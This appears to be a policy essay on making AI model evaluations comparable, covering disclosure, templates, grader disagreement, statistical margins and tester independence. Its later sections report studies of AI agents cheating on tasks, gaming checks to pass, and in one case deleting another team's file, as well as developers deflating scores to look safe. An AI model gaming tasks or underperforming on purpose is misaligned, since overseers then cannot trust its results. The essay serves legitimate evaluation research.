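A reporting requirement would be safer if it required a named test and let developers add a better one. For hiring tools, the named test could be the ratio of selection rates at the interview stage. For dangerous abilities, it could be an easy test that rules out weak models, with harder tests for the rest. In both cases, the authority should keep the list of tests outside the law so that it can replace tests quickly.

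### How much should the public see?

Developers have good reasons to withhold details. A question about making a weapon might teach someone how to do it, and a published question can end up in the training data of later models.

ISED suggests different levels of disclosure of dangerous details for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. The public might learn how the testers wrote and checked the questions, and see some invented examples, while a government institute sees the real questions. STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them in the report. One of its sample questions has the pathogen's name blacked out but still shows how much laboratory detail the model had to provide.

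A developer could abuse this exception by calling a weak test too sensitive to describe. The independent party's statement therefore has to be specific, such as "The testers got round the safeguards on every question" rather than "We reviewed the evaluation." The reviewer also needs enough time, which outside testers don't always get.

ISED proposes protecting test questions by keeping some of them private. If a model gets 90% on the public questions and 70% on private ones of the same difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones. Testers still disagree about how many questions to withhold. A small share may not be enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. ISED considers impartial outsiders well suited to keeping the private set. NIST has begun a similar programme that tests models on unseen data. It will start with models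 that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Can a template avoid box-ticking?

A fixed template makes omissions easy to spot, but it can encourage companies to write as little as possible in each box. ISED expects templates to become more common and warns that overly rigid ones may encourage gaming or hold back better methods.

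McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial answers by asking narrow questions. A developer can answer "How did you develop the test?" vaguely more easily than it can answer whether anyone independent checked the answer key. They also require all the information to be in the model report itself, so a developer can't refer readers to a paper that leaves some of the questions unanswered. To see whether different readers would agree, they had five people score two real reports with a nearly finished version of the standard, and then clarified the wording.

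*Evaluation Cards*, by contrast, doesn't require testers to fill in every field. Reuel and colleagues based its framework on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. Software collects most of the information from existing sources, because people have seldom adopted forms they have to fill in by hand. This let the framework cover thousands of models, but the software can only record what somebody has published. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields had an entry.

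A legal template could use fixed boxes for facts and free text for reasons. A box for the number of refusals would have made the 70 in the biology test easy to see. Companies would soon copy one another's explanations of why a test is valid, so the authority should read those answers itself and send the poor ones back.

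## Do different testers get the same result from the same definition?

Even if a law made every developer report on the same test in the same template, the results might not be comparable, because two competent teams can differ in how they choose the model's settings, run the test and mark the answers. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from government AI institutes, which have tested models together three times.

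### Who did what in the joint tests

The International Network's members published detailed papers on two of these exercises in January 2026. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how two models handled harmful requests in ten languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents.

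| Exercise | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore in all ten, Japan and Australia in one each |
| July 2025, first part | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, second part | Hacking exercises | The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia |

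For most of the results in the first two rows, only one institute ran the models, and the others translated tasks and marked answers. The exercises are therefore better evidence about marking and settings than about whether a second laboratory could repeat a whole test. The models are also far weaker than today's, so their scores matter less than the reasons for disagreement.

### When people and models mark the same answer

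In the February exercise, people and a "judge" model each decided whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained which hairs were suitable and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judge model accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

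Agents were harder to grade. One judge model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed it for starting, while some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished.

Disagreements like these can greatly change a score. Suppose people pass an agent on 40 of 100 tasks, and a judge model disagrees with them on 30. If the judge passes the agent on 25 of those and fails it on the other five, it passes the agent on 60 tasks in total. A tester can't correct for this by subtracting 20 points, because leniency varies. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both judges were stricter in Mandarin.

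People were not fully consistent either. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and they disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The right answer can also depend on which country's law applies. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian team pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

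Seah and colleagues give two pass rates for the same model in English, 57% in the section on Farsi and 60% in the section on French. They don't explain the difference, but one team may have left out tasks that nobody could assess. If the model passed 89 of the 156 tasks, leaving out eight that it didn't pass would raise its score from 57% to 60%.

### Which settings changed the score

In the hacking tests, the three institutes started from common settings and changed them one at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In both benchmarks, an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, but one model solved about 67% of the tasks on Intercode and 10% on Cybench. A standard that required developers to "test hacking ability" without naming the tasks would let them choose the benchmark.

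The next most important setting was *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the average Intercode score of one model, called E, fell by about 39%. The other, Model F, hardly changed, probably because two further settings already limited its randomness. (The paper's closing summary has the two models the wrong way round.)

Settings are hard to standardise because Model E did best at temperatures of 0.85 to 1.0 and Model F at 0.55, so any single temperature would favour one of them. Seah and colleagues suggest trying several settings on a few sample tasks and using the best for each model. A standard could specify that procedure instead of a temperature, so that testers put the same effort into choosing settings for each model.

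Repeated attempts also matter. Each model tried every task ten times, and on about half of the Intercode tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its average score is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Someone deciding whether to let an agent run a payroll needs the average result across attempts, but if the worry is an attacker who can keep trying, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success.

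Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Better models would probably have worked around many of these problems, but a tester whose environment had fewer of them might have reported higher scores for the same models.

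Other changes made little difference. Raising the limit on how much text a model could use from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no statistically significant effect. Today's models may make better use of a higher limit, so a standard should have testers recheck it for each generation of models.

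### The questions in the test and the questions it represents

Even with identical settings and perfect marking, testers would get different scores by chance. How much the scores differ depends on what they are supposed to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions the testers might have used.

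A simplified calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one k times. Let W be the average variance between answers to the same question, and B the variance between questions in the model's chance of being right. The 95% margins of error are roughly

benchmark accuracy: ±1.96 × √(W / (n × k))

generalised accuracy: ±1.96 × √(B / n + W / (n × k))

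Take a test with 200 questions. The model has a 95% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly and a 25% chance on each of the rest, so its accuracy is 60%. W is then 0.1175 and B is 0.1225, which gives these margins in percentage points:

| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±4.8 | ±1.5 |
| Generalised accuracy | ±6.8 | ±5.1 |

Repeating the questions shrinks the margin between testers who use the same questions much more than the margin between testers who write their own. If two testers use the same questions ten times each, their scores should usually be within about two points of each other. If each writes 200 questions of the same kind, the scores could easily differ by seven points. If a standard's questions are replaced every year, comparisons between years have to allow for the larger margin.

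Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three popular benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalised accuracy. A company could truthfully say its model beat a rival on GPQA-Diamond without having shown that it was better at such questions in general.

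The study also found that a common way of calculating the margin, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, is valid for generalised accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues recommend considering a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. This often gives a narrower margin from the same data, but it requires more assumptions, which testers should disclose and check.

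It can also show testers how to spend their money. The AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, word problems about penguins and logical arguments. On the penguin problems, they answered each question consistently, but did well on some questions and badly on others. On the logical arguments, their answers to the same question varied more. Adding new questions would therefore help more with the penguin problems, while repeating the same questions would be relatively more useful for the logical arguments.

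A precise score still doesn't make a test valid, because generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test.

### Developers follow a common protocol

Letting developers test their own models under common rules costs the public the least. They already have the hardware, the staff and access to versions without safeguards, and they don't have to reveal their secrets to anyone else.

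Even with a shared protocol, developers can bias the results when they test their own models. German banks used common rules and still produced low estimates of risk where this reduced the capital they had to hold. A developer could likewise choose the more lenient of two judge models, or a sampling temperature that impairs its model's performance when a low score would make the model look safe. The protocol would have to specify these choices, and someone independent would have to repeat a sample of the tests without warning.

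Secrecy makes such checks harder. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The government had not published the framework at the time, so outsiders could not check what the tests contained or what result would count as dangerous.

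The questions in a hacking test may have to stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide the marking rules, the number of attempts or the margin of error. Publishing those would let outsiders judge the method without seeing the questions. A developer that expects a bad result can also decline to take part, because the framework is voluntary.

### One outside body tests everyone

If one body tests every model, it can use the same questions, settings and graders throughout. It also pays only once for expensive questions, such as those built on unpublished software flaws.

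NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation follows this approach in selected areas. Kelley (2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*) reported in July that the program would grade models on exclusive data, which developers can't have trained on. A public agency also doesn't depend on developers for income, though a government may want a domestic company to do well.

A single body testing every developer's models could also repeat the same mistake in every test. In the joint exercise on agents, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that Kenya's institute had designed tasks and marked answers in Kiswahili, but they found no record that it had run any models. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Adan and colleagues can't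 show that this division of work caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice them had the least control over the tools. A central body would need outside reviewers who could change its methods as well as supply data. It would also need access to model versions without safeguards, which would require the developer's cooperation or a law.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates reveal

Private companies can also test many models in the same way. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8%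 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models.

One company applied the same definition of cheating to every agent, so differences between developers' definitions can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The gap is also much too large to be chance. It gives a business choosing between those two agents useful information that it could not have got from the developers' own reports.

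Smaller gaps are less informative. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck. Models with the same average can also behave very differently. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid the first model. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, according to Faisal, which should help buyers tell the two apart.

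The ranking also depends on what Gray Swan counts as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. Another tester might call that carelessness rather than cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't fully check how it classifies such cases.

Other testers have found quite different rates. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found all five leading models it tested cheating on hacking tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. An earlier NIST study of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of logs.

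Part of that difference comes from the denominator. In Kouremetis' study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so they cheated successfully in about 15% of all runs. That is still about 50 times NIST's figure. The rest of the difference may come from the models, the tasks or the way each team looked for cheating.

Testers usually rely on people or judge models to spot cheating, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks and has software record when an agent uses one. Two testers should then get the same count from the same runs, but they would miss cheating that used any other loophole.

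A low cheating rate also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests but sells private ones to developers, and that it is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes its own AI models. These business ties are a reason to want a second tester, though they don't mean the results are biased.

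### Accredited testers compete

A third arrangement is to let developers choose among approved testers. Competition could shorten the queue and bring in specialists, since a tester that is good at biology may not be good at hacking. A developer that disliked one tester's methods could also pay another to repeat the work.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has written a standard for such testers called AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires at least that testers be free to ask the model open-ended questions, have enough time and computing power, and control the scope, methods and presentation of the results. These conditions would prevent a developer from offering a tester two days and a list of approved questions. But they don't cover how to mark an answer, so two testers could follow AEF-1 and still disagree about a harmful answer that begins with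 a warning.

The minimum conditions for evaluations may also be hard to meet. Adan and colleagues examined eight evaluations with African evaluators and found that none documented all the conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. If regulators accepted only testers who met every condition, they might exclude the people who know a language or a country best, unless someone paid for the access and computing power.

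Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1's independence checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the test, but not recent jobs or job offers. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so the wider report was more informative than the checklist. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

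Funding is a harder problem because few organisations without ties to the industry can pay for this work. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that unrestricted donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of the non-profit evaluator's revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that much of the forum has similar ties. These ties don't show that any result is wrong, and by publishing the percentages Transluce discloses more than many organisations do. But a regulator that excluded everyone with such ties might have few experienced testers left.

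Testers paid by developers have a further reason to be lenient, since a developer can hire someone else. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In their experiment, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could collect a fee from developers and assign the testers itself.

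Accreditation would also have to check whether testers get the same results. Medical laboratories regularly receive identical samples, and a laboratory whose results differ too much from the others' has to find out why. An AI regulator could send every tester the same 200 recordings of agents at work and compare their marks with those of an expert panel. A tester whose judge model disagreed with the panel on 41% of the recordings would need to improve its marking before it assessed a real product. This would be fairly cheap, since nobody would have to run the agents again, but it would check only the marking. To check the whole process, several testers would have to run the full test on the same version of a model.

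Somebody would also have to collect the results, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has proposed a clearinghouse. Such a body could store the testers' methods and scores and flag large disagreements, while keeping dangerous questions confidential. It would need the power to make developers and testers submit their results. Otherwise, a developer could commission three tests and submit only the best result.
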